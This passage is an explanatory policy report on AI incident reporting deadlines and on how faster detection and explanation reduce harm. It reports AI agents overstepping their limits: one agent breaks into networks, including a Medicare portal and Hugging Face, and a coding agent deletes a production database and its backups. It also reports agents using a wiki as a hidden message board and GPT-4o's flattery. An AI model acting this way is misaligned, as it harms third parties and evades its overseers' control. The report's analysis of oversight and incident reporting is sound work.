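The EU's AI Act contains two reporting duties, one in Article 73 for providers of high-risk systems and one in Article 55 for providers of the most powerful general-purpose models. Article 55 requires providers to report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules. A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI signed in 2025, sets deadlines in days for these Article 55 reports.

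The table's Article 73 deadlines come from the European Commission's *Article 73* and Hennis (2026), *AI Incident Reporting Starts Below The Serious Incident Line*. The code's deadlines come from act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, and the American states' deadlines come from Fischer and Presta. The GDPR is the EU's data protection law, and NIS2 is its directive on the cybersecurity of essential services such as hospitals and power grids. The last row shows the US rule for drug manufacturers.

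| Rule and status | Trigger | Time allowed | Required content |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73 (not yet in effect) | Awareness of a serious incident | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | A first report, which may be incomplete, then a full one |
| EU general-purpose AI code (in effect for signatories) | Awareness that the provider's model was involved | 15 days; 10 for a death; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach; 2 for critical infrastructure | Dates, harm, chain of events, model and response; root cause later |
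| California, SB 53 (in effect) | Discovery of a critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Date, why it qualifies, short description, whether it involved internal use |
| New York, RAISE Act, and Illinois, SB 315 (from the start of 2027) | Knowledge of a critical safety incident | 72 hours | In New York: date, why it qualifies, short description |
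| GDPR (in effect) | Awareness of a personal data breach | 72 hours | Nature of the breach, people and records affected, likely consequences, response |
| NIS2 (in effect through national laws) | Awareness of a significant incident | 24 hours, then 72 hours, then a month after the second report | Suspected malice; first assessment; likely root cause |
| US drug-safety rule (in effect) | Receipt of a report of a serious, unexpected reaction | 15 calendar days | The individual case, then follow-up |

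The AI Office has had the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose AI since 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. Article 73 will matter only once the duties for high-risk systems begin, in December 2027 at the earliest. The GDPR's 72-hour deadline could also change. In November 2025, the Commission proposed extending it to 96 hours and dropping the duty to report breaches that are unlikely to pose a high risk.

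A 72-hour reporting deadline has little effect if hardly any incidents qualify. California's definition of a critical safety incident mostly requires death, injury or harm from a catastrophic risk, which means a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this materially increases catastrophic risk. Fischer and Presta conclude that no breakout so far has clearly met this definition, and New York and Illinois use essentially the same one.

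### What starts the clock

Suppose two companies must report failures within 15 days of discovering them. The first detects a failure within an hour but takes 16 days to report it. The second takes 200 days to notice a failure and reports it the next day. The authority hears about the first failure after 16 days and the second after 201, but only the first company has missed the deadline.

If a reporting deadline starts at detection, it adds legal risk only when a company finds a failure, and a company that never looks has less to report. This doesn't mean that companies avoid looking to escape the deadline, since a failure that grows undetected can do them far more harm than a late report.

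Under Article 73, a provider must report immediately once it has established that its system caused the incident, or that this is reasonably likely, and no later than 15 days after becoming aware of the incident. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) says the deadlines start when the provider is aware of a potentially serious incident and has also found a likely causal link. On that reading, a provider that takes six weeks to suspect its own system still has 15 days left to report. The text seems stricter, because the 15-day limit depends only on awareness. However, the Act defines a serious incident as one to which an AI system has led, directly or indirectly, so a provider could argue that it wasn't aware of a serious incident until it suspected its system.

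The code's reporting deadlines start to run when the provider learns that its model was involved. This attribution can come well after detection. An AI company might know for weeks that somebody has broken into a customer's network before it learns that its own agent did it.

"Aware" is also a matter of degree. Under the GDPR, the European Data Protection Board's guidelines treat an organisation as aware once it is reasonably certain that a breach has compromised personal data, and they allow a short investigation first. Some allowance is necessary because a single odd log entry shouldn't start a legal deadline, but it gives the organisation some control over when the deadline starts.

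OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* shows how this could happen without bad faith. The company first triages and investigates a potential incident, then analyses whether the law requires a report. If "discovery" means the moment when staff decide that an incident meets the legal definition, much of the investigation takes place before the deadline starts to run. But if staff "discover" an incident as soon as they learn the facts, the company may already be late by the time they make that decision.

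Under the version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in 2025, the 72-hour reporting period would have started either when the developer learned of an incident or when it learned enough to form a reasonable belief that one had occurred. Lawmakers have since amended the act, but the reasonable-belief standard is a good idea because a court can use emails and tickets to judge what a company had reason to believe.

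Drug regulators go further and start a manufacturer's 15-day deadline when it receives a report with an identifiable patient, an identifiable reporter, a suspect drug and a reaction. For a spontaneous report, the manufacturer doesn't have to decide whether the drug caused the reaction. Under a similar rule, Services Australia's deadline would have started to run when OpenAI's email arrived, even though nobody read it for a day and a half.

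An AI provider with millions of users couldn't forward every complaint, but it could apply the drug rule to complaints that describe a death, a serious injury or a break-in. This wouldn't cover failures that nobody complains about, but a regulator can at least require providers to report when those failures began. The code already calls for the start and end dates of an incident, or the best approximation, so the AI Office could calculate time-to-detection for each report it receives, although no rule limits how long detection may take.

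### One break-in under two regimes

Suppose a provider's agent breaks into a European hospital's network on 1 March and copies patient records. The hospital falls under NIS2, the provider has signed the general-purpose AI code, and the incident is serious enough to require reporting under both.

| Date | Event | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March | The agent gets in | No clock starts |
| 20 March, 9am | The hospital recognises the intrusion | NIS2 clock starts |
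| 21 March, 9am | | Hospital's early warning due |
| 23 March, 9am | | Hospital's fuller notification due |
| 24 March | The hospital traces the traffic and contacts the provider | Provider's clock arguably starts |
| 2 April | The provider confirms that the agent was its own | Provider's clock certainly starts |
| 7 April | | Provider's initial report due, if its clock started on 2 April |
| 23 April | | Hospital's final report due, if it sent its notification on 23 March |

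Even if both organisations meet every deadline, the AI Office may not hear from the provider until 37 days after the break-in, which goes unnoticed for the first 19 days.

It is debatable whether the reporting period began on 24 March or nine days later, on 2 April. If the hospital's message made the provider aware of its model's involvement, the report was due on 29 March. If the period began only when the provider confirmed that involvement, each day it spent checking postponed the deadline by a day. The code also covers cases where a provider suspects with reasonable likelihood that its model was responsible, which favours the earlier date if the hospital's evidence was good.

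The hospital would also have to notify its data protection authority under the GDPR by 23 March. In California, the provider probably wouldn't have to report the incident at all, because nobody was hurt.

### Reporting in stages

An organisation that has to send one complete report has a reason to wait until it understands what happened. Staged reporting removes that reason by requiring different information at different times. Under NIS2, for example, the early warning is due within 24 hours and mainly has to indicate whether the organisation suspects a malicious act and whether other countries could be affected. The notification due within 72 hours adds a first assessment of severity and impact. The likely root cause is not required until the final report.

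Similarly, the initial report under the AI code covers what happened, what harm resulted and what the provider has done, but not the root cause analysis. If the provider lacks some of the facts, it must record that they are missing. act legal describes this as a duty to report what is known at the time. The provider then sends an update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days of its resolution.

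In the Medicare incident, a useful first notice could have said which portal the agent had entered and when, what it appeared to have accessed, and that OpenAI didn't yet know why.

An early notice can also protect the evidence. Article 73 requires a provider to tell the authorities before its investigation alters the system in a way that could affect later study of the causes. The obvious danger is that a provider retrains the system in a hurry and keeps no copy of the version that failed. Restoring an older version is usually harmless as long as somebody keeps the faulty one.

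The final deadline can also fall before an investigation is finished. The UK AI Security Institute took 87 days to publish its study of the July attacks. It isn't bound by the code, but if it were, and containment counted as resolution, its final report would have been due on 26 September, nearly four weeks before the study appeared. If investigators must give a root cause by a fixed date, they will sometimes guess. Regulators should accept "cause unknown" in a final report, along with a list of the explanations tested and a date for the next update.

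### OpenAI's own targets

On 16 September 2026, OpenAI published voluntary deadlines for disclosing misconduct by its models. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that any employee can flag a suspected case, which the company's safety and alignment teams review. Each case then goes on one of three tracks. OpenAI will publish a case within six business days if it is ready for disclosure, or within 12 if it needs a minor investigation. Cases that need a larger investigation will take longer, with no fixed deadline.

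Six business days are at least eight calendar days, and 12 business days are at least 16 calendar days, slightly more than California allows. But OpenAI's targets cover much milder incidents than California's law, and they lead to a public account rather than a confidential report to a state agency.

The main weakness is that OpenAI classifies the cases itself. Its slowest track will generally take complex cases involving third parties, which people outside the company most need to know about. The Medicare incident would probably have been put on that track. OpenAI says it may issue an initial notice before an investigation ends, but it doesn't promise one, and legal or security obligations can delay the details. Employees who want a case disclosed can appeal to senior leadership if colleagues overrule them, which is a real safeguard, though the appeal stays inside the company.

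The six cases that OpenAI released with the targets also show that such targets leave out the time between an incident's onset and its detection. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* says that the company observed the behaviour in the previous six months, but Fried and Sabin date the earliest incident to October. If both are right, at least four and a half months passed before OpenAI detected that incident. A promise to publish within six or 12 business days would not have shortened that delay.

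### Did OpenAI have to report the Hugging Face attack?

OpenAI told the AI Office about its agents' attack on Hugging Face in July. It did not report two other incidents, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. In one, its agents used a German-language wiki as a message board. In the other, according to independent researchers, they targeted RubyGems, a public software registry, in May. OpenAI said its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and that it couldn't confirm the more serious allegations.

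The law may not have required even the Hugging Face report. The Act recognises four kinds of serious incident: death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of legal obligations that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. Fischer and Presta think the attack arguably fits none of them. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Herbosch and Bastians (2026) take the opposite view of this case but warn that future incidents may not be reportable.

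Under the Commission's non-binding guidelines, serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches. The code sets a five-day deadline specifically for such breaches, so OpenAI had at least made a commitment that seems to cover the attack. The deadline suggests that the Act covers them too, but the code is meant to help companies comply with the Act and can't widen its scope.

Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises a further difficulty. The attack began in a test environment, and the Act exempts research and testing on a model before it reaches the market, except testing in real-world conditions. An agent attacking another company over the internet is certainly operating in real-world conditions, but OpenAI hadn't planned a real-world test, and a court might find that this matters.

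Whether the companies disclosed enough is a separate dispute. The AI Office judged the documents OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily disclosed insufficient and sent both companies requests for information, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises the Euronews report. The requests concern the Hugging Face attack and Anthropic's three break-ins, and are not findings that either company broke the law. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, said they covered "security, external evaluation and monitoring how models are used".

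Outsiders can't check whether OpenAI reported on time either. On 8 September, Hennis (2026) noted in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* that neither the Commission nor OpenAI would say when the report had arrived. (Hennis believed the report concerned the wiki, which conflicts with Euractiv's later account.) Publishing the dates of onset, detection and filing for each report would settle such questions without revealing anything sensitive.

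### How short a deadline should be

The argument for a short deadline is that other people can act on a warning before anyone knows the cause. A hospital can change its passwords, and a regulator can ask other providers to look for the same behaviour. According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* (2025), the Commission's draft guidance on Article 73 lists early warning as one of the purposes of reporting.

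Short deadlines surely produce false reports, which is a common objection to them, but the burden depends on how much each report demands. Suppose a provider investigates 50 suspected incidents a year and ten turn out to be real. With 15 days to check, it might report 12 of them, and with 24 hours it might report 40. The shorter deadline would send the authority 28 extra notices a year, or about one a fortnight, and it would hear about the real incidents up to two weeks sooner. With 30 such providers, it would receive about 16 extra notices a week. That is manageable if each notice is a short form and somebody has the job of reading them.

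The consultancy RSM objects that the Act's deadlines effectively require companies to identify, investigate and escalate a problem within hours, and that many companies already face other rules such as NIS2 and the GDPR. The overlap is a nuisance, as the hospital's two notices show, and a shared form would help. But the objection about the deadlines is much weaker if the first notice doesn't have to include the results of an investigation.

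Premature conclusions are a more serious risk. Anthropic published an explanation of its models' break-ins in July and withdrew it in September, and a company rushing to meet a deadline could easily do the same. Delaying the notice would have held back information about which organisations the models had entered, which was useful whatever the cause. It would be better to put the facts and the suspected cause in separate parts of the report, and to let the company revise the second part without penalty.

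Legal exposure is the hardest objection to answer, because a company that reports early may give evidence to people who will sue it. The code states that reporting "is not an admission of wrongdoing", and the US drug rule has a similar clause for manufacturers' reports. Such clauses help, but they don't prevent an investigation. The Commission can fine a provider of general-purpose models up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, and the AI Office's requests followed incidents that OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed themselves. If regulators pursue disclosed incidents harder than those that outsiders uncover, companies will disclose less. The penalty for concealing an incident should therefore be clearly larger than any penalty for what an honest report reveals.

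Australia now has to choose between these options. In November 2026, its government accepted 18 recommendations from a review of the Medicare incident. One is to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", and another suggests protections for companies that disclose incidents and near misses, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). The protections would resemble existing Australian rules that limit how the government can use what companies tell it about cyberattacks. A third recommendation, however, raises the possibility of a criminal offence for companies that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent harm by their models.

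Prime Minister Albanese described the recommendations more firmly, as including mandatory reporting, and the government plans to introduce a bill in 2027, according to Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic have both said they would welcome a legal duty to report. The recommendations don't specify a deadline in hours or when it would start to run. If a 72-hour limit had applied from the day by which OpenAI's security team had written up the Medicare incident, Services Australia would have received the email by 15 August, 26 days earlier than it did but still 57 days after the agent got in.

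## When faster detection and explanation reduce harm

An earlier warning helps only if some of the harm is still to come, so its value depends on how the harm is spread over time. If the agent in the Medicare portal had finished its work in June, a warning in August could not have undone what the agent did, though it would have protected Services Australia from later incidents.

### A formula for harm

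A simple formula adds the harm of the first failure to the harm of its recurrences:

harm ≈ r(Td + Tc) + λmTx

- r is the harm per hour while the failure continues
- Td is the time to detect it
- Tc is the time from detection to containment
- λ is how often the failure recurs after containment
- m is the harm each recurrence does
- Tx is the time from containment to a correct explanation and fix

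(Tx starts later than time-to-explanation and includes building the fix.)

Suppose an airline's AI assistant cancels the wrong bookings, affecting 10 users an hour. The airline notices after 48 hours and takes two more hours to block the requests that cause the problem. The block is imperfect, so the failure returns every 30 days on average and affects 50 users each time, until engineers fix the cause 90 days after containment. The first failure harms 10 × (48 + 2) = 500 users, and the recurrences harm (1/30) × 50 × 90 = 150 users.

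Detecting the failure an hour sooner spares 10 users, while explaining it a day sooner spares fewer than two. But this comparison depends heavily on the numbers used.

| Situation | First failure | Recurrences | Spared by halving Td | Spared by halving Tx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 500 | 150 | 240 | 75 |
| Detection takes 4 hours | 60 | 150 | 20 | 75 |
| The failure returns every week | 500 | 643 | 240 | 321 |
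| Each recurrence lasts 50 hours | 500 | 1,500 | 960 | 750 |
| The failure never returns | 500 | 0 | 240 | 0 |

An airline that already detects failures within four hours gains more from explaining them faster. Halving containment time would spare only 10 users in the original example, because containment is already quick.

A recurrence originally harms 50 users because staff recognise the failure and stop it within five hours. In the fourth row, they are as slow as they were the first time, so each recurrence harms 500. Faster detection then shortens all four episodes, so it spares more users than faster explanation does, even though the recurrences do most of the harm.

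The airline could prevent recurrences by switching the assistant off until it had a fix, but then everyone would lose the assistant for 90 days. That loss, which the formula leaves out, is another reason to explain a failure quickly.

### When the hourly harm changes

The formula suits a constant fault with steady traffic, but late detection is especially harmful when a failure is growing. In Anthropic's routing bug of 2025, the share of misrouted requests rose from 0.8% in early August to 16% in the worst hour. With equal traffic, that hour would have affected 20 times as many requests as an hour in early August.

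Harm can also reach its maximum before anyone detects the incident. Suppose the assistant cancels 100 bookings an hour for five hours, after which there are none left to cancel. The total is again 500, but cutting detection time from 48 hours to 24 saves no bookings. If containment takes two hours, the airline would have to notice the problem in less than three hours to save any.

Data theft may follow this pattern. Barbara Kay of the security company McAfee said in Infosecurity Magazine's *Orgs can reduce breach costs* that a breach does most damage at the beginning, when the intruder first takes records. McAfee, which sponsored the research the article discusses, concluded that organisations should detect breaches faster. That follows only if they can detect them soon enough to interrupt the theft. If the intruder takes the records on the first day, detecting the breach after 100 days instead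 of 200 won't recover them.

### Nine seconds

On Friday 24 April 2026, an AI coding agent deleted the production database, and the backups stored with it, of PocketOS, a small company whose software runs car rental businesses. The agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, had been assigned a routine task in a test environment. Jer Crane, the company's founder, gave a first-hand account in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The deletion took nine seconds, and within ten minutes Crane had alerted the chief executive of Railway, which hosted the database.

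Time-to-detection was at most ten minutes, which is excellent, but it made no difference to the deletion because no person could have intervened in the nine seconds it took.

Much of the harm came afterwards and depended on the time to recover the data, which the formula doesn't include. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars from businesses that had no record of their bookings. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and spent the day helping customers reconstruct the rest from payment records, calendars and emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't say whether it could recover the data.

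Mahmoud Abdelwahab of Railway wrote in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that Railway had recovered the database and the customer had all its data back. Railway keeps separate offsite backups for disasters, but the deletion had made backups look unavailable in its interface. A rehearsed recovery procedure would probably have helped PocketOS's customers far more than a faster alarm.

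Railway's dashboard already let users undo a deletion for 48 hours, but its programming interface, which the agent used, did not. Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026), published on 1 May, announced the same 48-hour window for the programming interface. Abdelwahab describes the principle as "make the destructive thing slow, make the recoverable thing fast".

With an undo window, detection speed matters in a different way:

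expected harm = L × P(Td > 48 hours)

If a deletion can be reversed only within a fixed window, the expected loss is about P × L, where P is the probability that detection takes longer than the window and L is the loss if nobody reverses the deletion. This assumes that undoing the deletion is quick and that little goes wrong in the meantime. If the window is between 10 and 64 hours, detecting a deletion in ten minutes instead of ten hours makes little difference to whether the data survives, but a deletion at 5pm on Friday that staff notice at 9am on Monday is permanent because 64 hours have passed. The window should be longer than the longest period when nobody is likely to look.

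Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the data, and it answered that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test environment. Such answers are weak evidence, as the experiments on Mythos 5 showed, but Railway didn't need a better one, because an undo window works whatever the agent's reasons were. The window protects only data on Railway, though, and the same agent might do equal damage on another company's systems. Preventing that would require an explanation of the agent's behaviour, or similar protection everywhere it works.

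Some actions can't be undone. Nobody can recall a leaked password, and the false tip to the Philadelphia police could at best be withdrawn. Crane's proposal of a confirmation step that an agent can't complete by itself makes sense for these actions. It is best limited to them, because requiring it for everything would be a nuisance and people who approve hundreds of requests a day probably stop reading them.

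### Harm that appears months later

In some failures, as with rofecoxib, the harm appears long after exposure. Suppose 10 people an hour start using a companion chatbot that eventually harms 1% of them, and the harm takes 180 days to appear. By the time the first case can appear, 43,200 people have started using it, and 432 of them will be harmed. If the provider then takes 48 hours to detect the problem and two more to withdraw the chatbot, another 500 people start using it, which adds five cases. Halving the detection time would prevent two or three of the 437 cases.

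An early sign of the harm would be much more useful. If worsening sleep predicted the harm after 30 days, and the provider was measuring sleep, only 7,700 people would start before the withdrawal and about 77 would be harmed.

Withdrawing the chatbot also doesn't help people who have already used it. Cases keep appearing at 2.4 a day for the next 180 days, unless somebody works out why the chatbot causes harm and how to help the people affected. If that explanation leads to a complete remedy, finding it a day sooner prevents 2.4 cases, the same number as withdrawing the chatbot a day sooner. Explanation is therefore worth much more here than in the airline example.

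A provider could limit exposure by offering a new chatbot to 1% of users for the first six months. About four people would be harmed instead of 432. But four cases could easily escape notice, and few companies would wait six months before releasing every update.

### Are breaches cheaper when organisations respond faster?

IBM's annual study of data breaches is the obvious place to look for evidence that speed reduces harm. The Ponemon Institute, a research firm, interviews people at organisations that have had a breach, and IBM compares costs by how long the organisations took to identify and contain it (Td + Tc in the formula). The 2026 figures come from Baker Donelson's *Ten Takeaways from IBM's 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026), and the earlier ones from IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* (2025).

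| Edition | Average cost, under 200 days | Average cost, over 200 days | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $4.07 million | $5.46 million | $1.39 million |
| 2025 | $3.87 million | $5.01 million | $1.14 million |
| 2026 | $4.32 million | $5.65 million | $1.33 million |

Longer breaches cost about 30% more than shorter ones in every edition of the *Cost of a Data Breach Report*. SecureWorld's *2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026) attributes the difference almost entirely to how fast the organisation responded. The data don't support that, because longer and shorter breaches may be different kinds of breach.

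Small breaches may be easier to close. Suppose small ones cost $3.3 million and large ones $6.7 million, however long they last. If 70% of the short breaches are small and 70% of the long ones are large, the averages are about $4.3 million and $5.7 million. These are close to IBM's 2026 figures, even though closing a breach faster saves no money in this example.

IBM's 2025 report contains signs of such confounding. Breaches that began with an employee's mistake took 213 days and cost $3.62 million on average, while those by malicious insiders took 260 days and cost $4.92 million. This $1.3 million difference is larger than that year's gap between short and long breaches. If mistakes are more common in the short group, part of that gap reflects the type of breach. Slow breaches are also not necessarily large. Jia, Pan and Shan, in *Timing and Scale of U.S. Data Breaches*, analysed 19,255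 incidents and found that organisations reported insider breaches about 79 days later than external ones, although the insider breaches affected fewer records.

The costs are estimates that interviewees mark on a number line, and IBM acknowledges that the sample doesn't permit margins of error. People who remember a long investigation may well estimate a higher cost. Emerging Europe's *Policy without control* (2026) adds that IBM sells some of the security products its findings favour.

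IBM also counts the investigation as part of a breach's cost, so a longer investigation makes the breach more expensive even if nobody outside the organisation suffers more. The added expense is real, but it's a poor measure of harm to the people whose data leaked.

IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026) converts the average cost of a breach, $4.99 million, to $1,100 an hour. Dividing by the full 247 days gives about $840 an hour, while dividing by the 183 days before identification gives about $1,140, so IBM seems to have left out the time spent on containment. Many costs, such as notifying customers, arise however long the breach lasts, so neither figure is what an organisation would save by responding an hour sooner. If the short breaches averaged 150 days and the long ones 344, the $1.33 million difference in their costs would come to about $290 an hour,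 and confounding could account for some of that.

Costs over time don't follow response times closely either. Between the 2021 and 2024 editions, the average time to identify and contain a breach fell from 287 days to 258, while the average cost rose from $4.24 million to $4.88 million. Inflation and larger fines could have offset any savings from faster responses.

Ponemon's study of 2009 breaches found that organisations could even spend more by moving too fast, according to eWeek's *Data Breaches Cost More if Enterprises Move Too Fast*. For example, a company might notify 100,000 people when the missing disk held data on only 50,000. This is a reason not to rush conclusions about who was affected, but it has little bearing on detection.

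Faster responses probably save some money, because each day of disruption adds to the cost. IBM's figures are consistent with either a large or a small saving.

### When a rollback is enough

Engineers often stop a failure before they understand it. Surfing Complexity's *Dear researchers* (2026) distinguishes debugging, which aims to find the source of a problem and fix it permanently, from incident response, which aims to get the system healthy again quickly. Responders undo a recent change because the trouble started soon after it. This timing is weak evidence, but in the airline example, waiting for stronger evidence would harm 10 more users an hour.

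Chen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services*, found that code bugs caused 21.5% of the Microsoft incidents they examined in depth, but code changes made up only 7.6% of the fixes. Engineers used quicker measures such as rollback (restoring an earlier version) and may have corrected the code later.

Rolling back to an older version can end a failure that nobody has explained yet, if a recent change caused the failure, the older version still works, and nobody reintroduces the change before understanding it. OpenAI ended GPT-4o's flattery this way in 2025. The older version may not work if the faulty one has left bad data behind. In one incident in *Failures and Fixes* (2020), bad data in a cache made the previous version look broken too, and the responders abandoned the rollback. An AI agent with a long-term memory could have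 the same problem, because the restored model would read notes that the faulty one had written.

Rolling back can also help explain a failure, because it tests the suspected cause, although it doesn't prove it. Responders in another incident wished they had rolled back, because it "would have fixed it and given information about root cause".

Other quick measures only hide the fault. *Does The Cloud Need Stabilizing?* (2018) describes engineers who restart machines instead of fixing programs that gradually use up their memory. Restarting every seven days prevents failures if the memory takes ten days to fill, but if traffic doubles and it fills in five, the failures return, perhaps after everyone who knew the reason for the restarts has left. An old workaround similarly hid Anthropic's compiler fault for months, until engineers removed it. In both cases λ looks like zero until the conditions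 change.

Rollback is also unreliable when the older versions share the fault. In the UK AI Security Institute's simulations, most of the other models tested also attempted an attack at least once, so replacing Mythos 5 with one of them might have made attacks rarer without stopping them.

Recurrences may also come too soon for a slow explanation to prevent them. According to *Automatic Root Cause Analysis via Large Language Models for Cloud Incidents* (2023), 93.8% of recurring incidents reappeared within 20 days. If the airline's three expected recurrences followed that pattern, about 141 of the 150 users would be harmed in the first 20 days. Cutting the explanation from 90 days to 45 would then spare at most nine users instead of 75, so the airline would need an explanation within days. However, the pattern may partly reflect fixes that prevented later recurrences.

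The explanation of an earlier failure can help with a new one if the two failures are alike. *Automated Root Causing of Cloud Incidents using In-Context Learning with GPT-4* (2024) reports that 18.8% of cloud incidents closely matched an earlier one and 10.7% resembled no recorded incident. The rest fell in between, and even closely matched incidents can have different causes.

### What evidence on AI incidents would be needed

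The Medicare intrusion seems to have done little damage, though OpenAI took up to 54 days to detect it. Crane detected the database deletion within ten minutes, but the deletion disrupted at least dozens of hours of other people's work. Researchers who pooled such cases could conclude that slow detection is better, so they would have to compare failures of the same kind.

The data for each failure would need to include the times of onset, detection, containment and explanation, the number of people exposed, any recurrences, and the harm done in each period. A single total for harm can't show how much happened before anyone could have acted.

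No public dataset appears to combine these. Chen and colleagues found that generative-AI incidents took about 72% longer to mitigate than incidents in other Microsoft services, but they couldn't publish the actual times because of company policy. Bajaj's 36 public incidents have detection times but are too few and too varied for the comparison. In *SoK*, Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026) propose the delay between detection and containment as one test of whether AI is fit for critical infrastructure such as power grids. They derive it from the constraints operators work under, which makes it sensible to measure but doesn't show how much harm a shorter delay prevents.

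Public incident records are growing quickly. Mills (2026) reports in *75% of Businesses Report AI Failures, Breaches, and Bias* that the AI Incident Database added 179 entries between August and October 2026. But descriptions of harm can be unreliable. The AI-generated summary in OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) mentions a 30-hour outage and significant data loss. In Crane's account, the 30 hours was how long Railway had gone without an answer about recovery, and Railway has since recovered the data.

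Companies could produce better evidence from their own logs. Failures that begin on a Friday evening are probably similar to those that begin on a Tuesday morning, but staff are likely to notice the Friday ones later. If the Friday failures harm more people per thousand requests, the delay is a plausible reason. A company introducing a new monitor could get stronger evidence by choosing at random which products get it first and comparing the harm from failures in each group. Letting teams volunteer would bias the comparison, because the keenest teams probably handle failures better already.

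## How averages mislead and how planted failures test readiness

An organisation that times its failures will usually want a single summary number. The average, which is the obvious choice, can get worse when the organisation gets better at finding failures. Suppose a company detected ten failures last year, after 2, 3, 5, 6, 8, 9, 12, 15, 20 and 320 hours. The mean is 40 hours, although nine of the failures took 20 hours or less. The median is 8.5 hours.

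The company then searches its old records and finds an eleventh failure, which had gone unnoticed for 1,440 hours (60 days). The mean rises to about 167 hours, even though the company's alarms are no slower and it now finds failures it used to miss. A manager whose bonus depended on a low mean would therefore have a reason not to search.

The median rises only from 8.5 hours to 9, so it is the better summary here. But it is stable because it doesn't depend on how slow the slow cases are. If the 320-hour failure had lasted 3,200 hours, the median would be the same.

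The median also depends on what counts as one failure. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes an Anthropic model that filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live US State Department website during tests in May and August. The department processed none of them. Depending on the counting rule, the applications could count as one incident, two or 20. If the company in the example counted its 320-hour failure as 20 incidents, its original median would rise from 8.5 hours to 320.

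### Why a real improvement can look like a decline

Detection times tend to have a heavy tail, meaning that a few very large values make up much of the total. In the example, one failure accounts for 320 of the first 400 hours. Suppose the company splits the ten failures at random into two groups of five, and a new monitor would have shortened every detection time in one group by 10%. Whichever group contains the 320-hour failure has the higher mean, even after the reduction, so there is a 50% chance that the monitor will seem to have made detection slower.

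Štěpán Davidovič's Google report *Incident Metrics in SRE* (site reliability engineering, the work of keeping online services running) tests the same idea on real records. Davidovič repeatedly drew two random groups of incidents from each of three companies' records, shortened the recorded durations in one group, and compared the groups' MTTR, here the mean time from the start of an incident to its repair. Nash's slides, *The Scary Truth About Incident Metrics* (2022), give the dataset sizes, and FireHydrant's *What Are MTTx Metrics Good For?* quotes the results.

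| Company | Incidents in the data | Of these, in 2019 | Simulations in which MTTR didn't improve | Simulations showing a gain of at least 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 798 | 173 | 38% | 49% |
| B | 350 | 103 | 40% | 50% |
| C | 2,186 | 609 | 20% | 64% |

Every simulation included a real improvement, but the mean still got worse in about two in five simulations for companies A and B. This happened least often for Company C, which had the most incidents.

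A formula shows how the number of incidents matters. If each group has n incidents and the true reduction is a fraction c, then

chance that the mean moves the wrong way ≈ Φ(−z), where z = c × mean × √n ÷ (standard deviation × √(1 + (1 − c)²))

Φ(−z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below −z. The standard deviation measures how widely the times are spread. It is about two and a half times the mean in the ten-failure example, and the table assumes a slightly smaller value of twice the mean.

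| Incidents in each group | True reduction | Chance that the mean moves the wrong way |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10% | 40% |
| 300 | 10% | 26% |
| 2,000 | 10% | 5% |
| 50 | 50% | 6% |

A company with 50 incidents a year can expect to notice if it halves its detection times, but it is unlikely to notice a 10% improvement, which would take about 2,000 incidents a year. Few AI developers will have even 50 serious incidents a year.

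The median keeps one extreme case from dominating, but 50 widely scattered times are still too few to reveal a small change reliably. If the logarithms of the times follow a bell curve, a common model for this kind of data, the median of 50 incidents rises about 37% of the time even after the times are reduced by 10%.

### Are longer incidents worse?

The software company Verica collected public reports of software failures in the Verica Open Incident Database (VOID). The first VOID report, in 2021, covered 1,803 incident reports from 598 organisations, according to ITOps Times. A year later the database had almost 10,000 reports from 613 organisations, its founder, Nash (2022), said in *Rethinking Reliability*.

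Nash's team repeated Davidovič's experiment on about 7,000 incidents from nine or ten companies. About a third of the time, MTTR appeared to get longer even though the incidents in one group had become shorter. In a later talk, *Comparing Apples and Volkswagens*, Nash said that only one company, with thousands of incidents, came close to showing the true 10% change, and even its results were sometimes wrong.

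The second VOID report compared the duration of roughly 7,000 incidents with the severity shown on companies' status pages and found no correlation, apart from a tiny effect at two companies. One of the longest incidents in Nash's examples, at 116 hours, was a video company updating its logs.

This is consistent with the idea that faster responses reduce harm. In announcing the report, Verica mentioned two common expectations, that longer incidents are worse and that companies resolve severe ones quickly because everyone works on them. Both can be true. Suppose a severe outage costs $10,000 an hour and ends after two hours because 20 engineers drop everything, while a minor one costs $100 an hour and lasts three days because nobody has time to fix it. The severe outage costs $20,000 and the minor one $7,200, but each further hour of the severe outage would have cost another $10,000.

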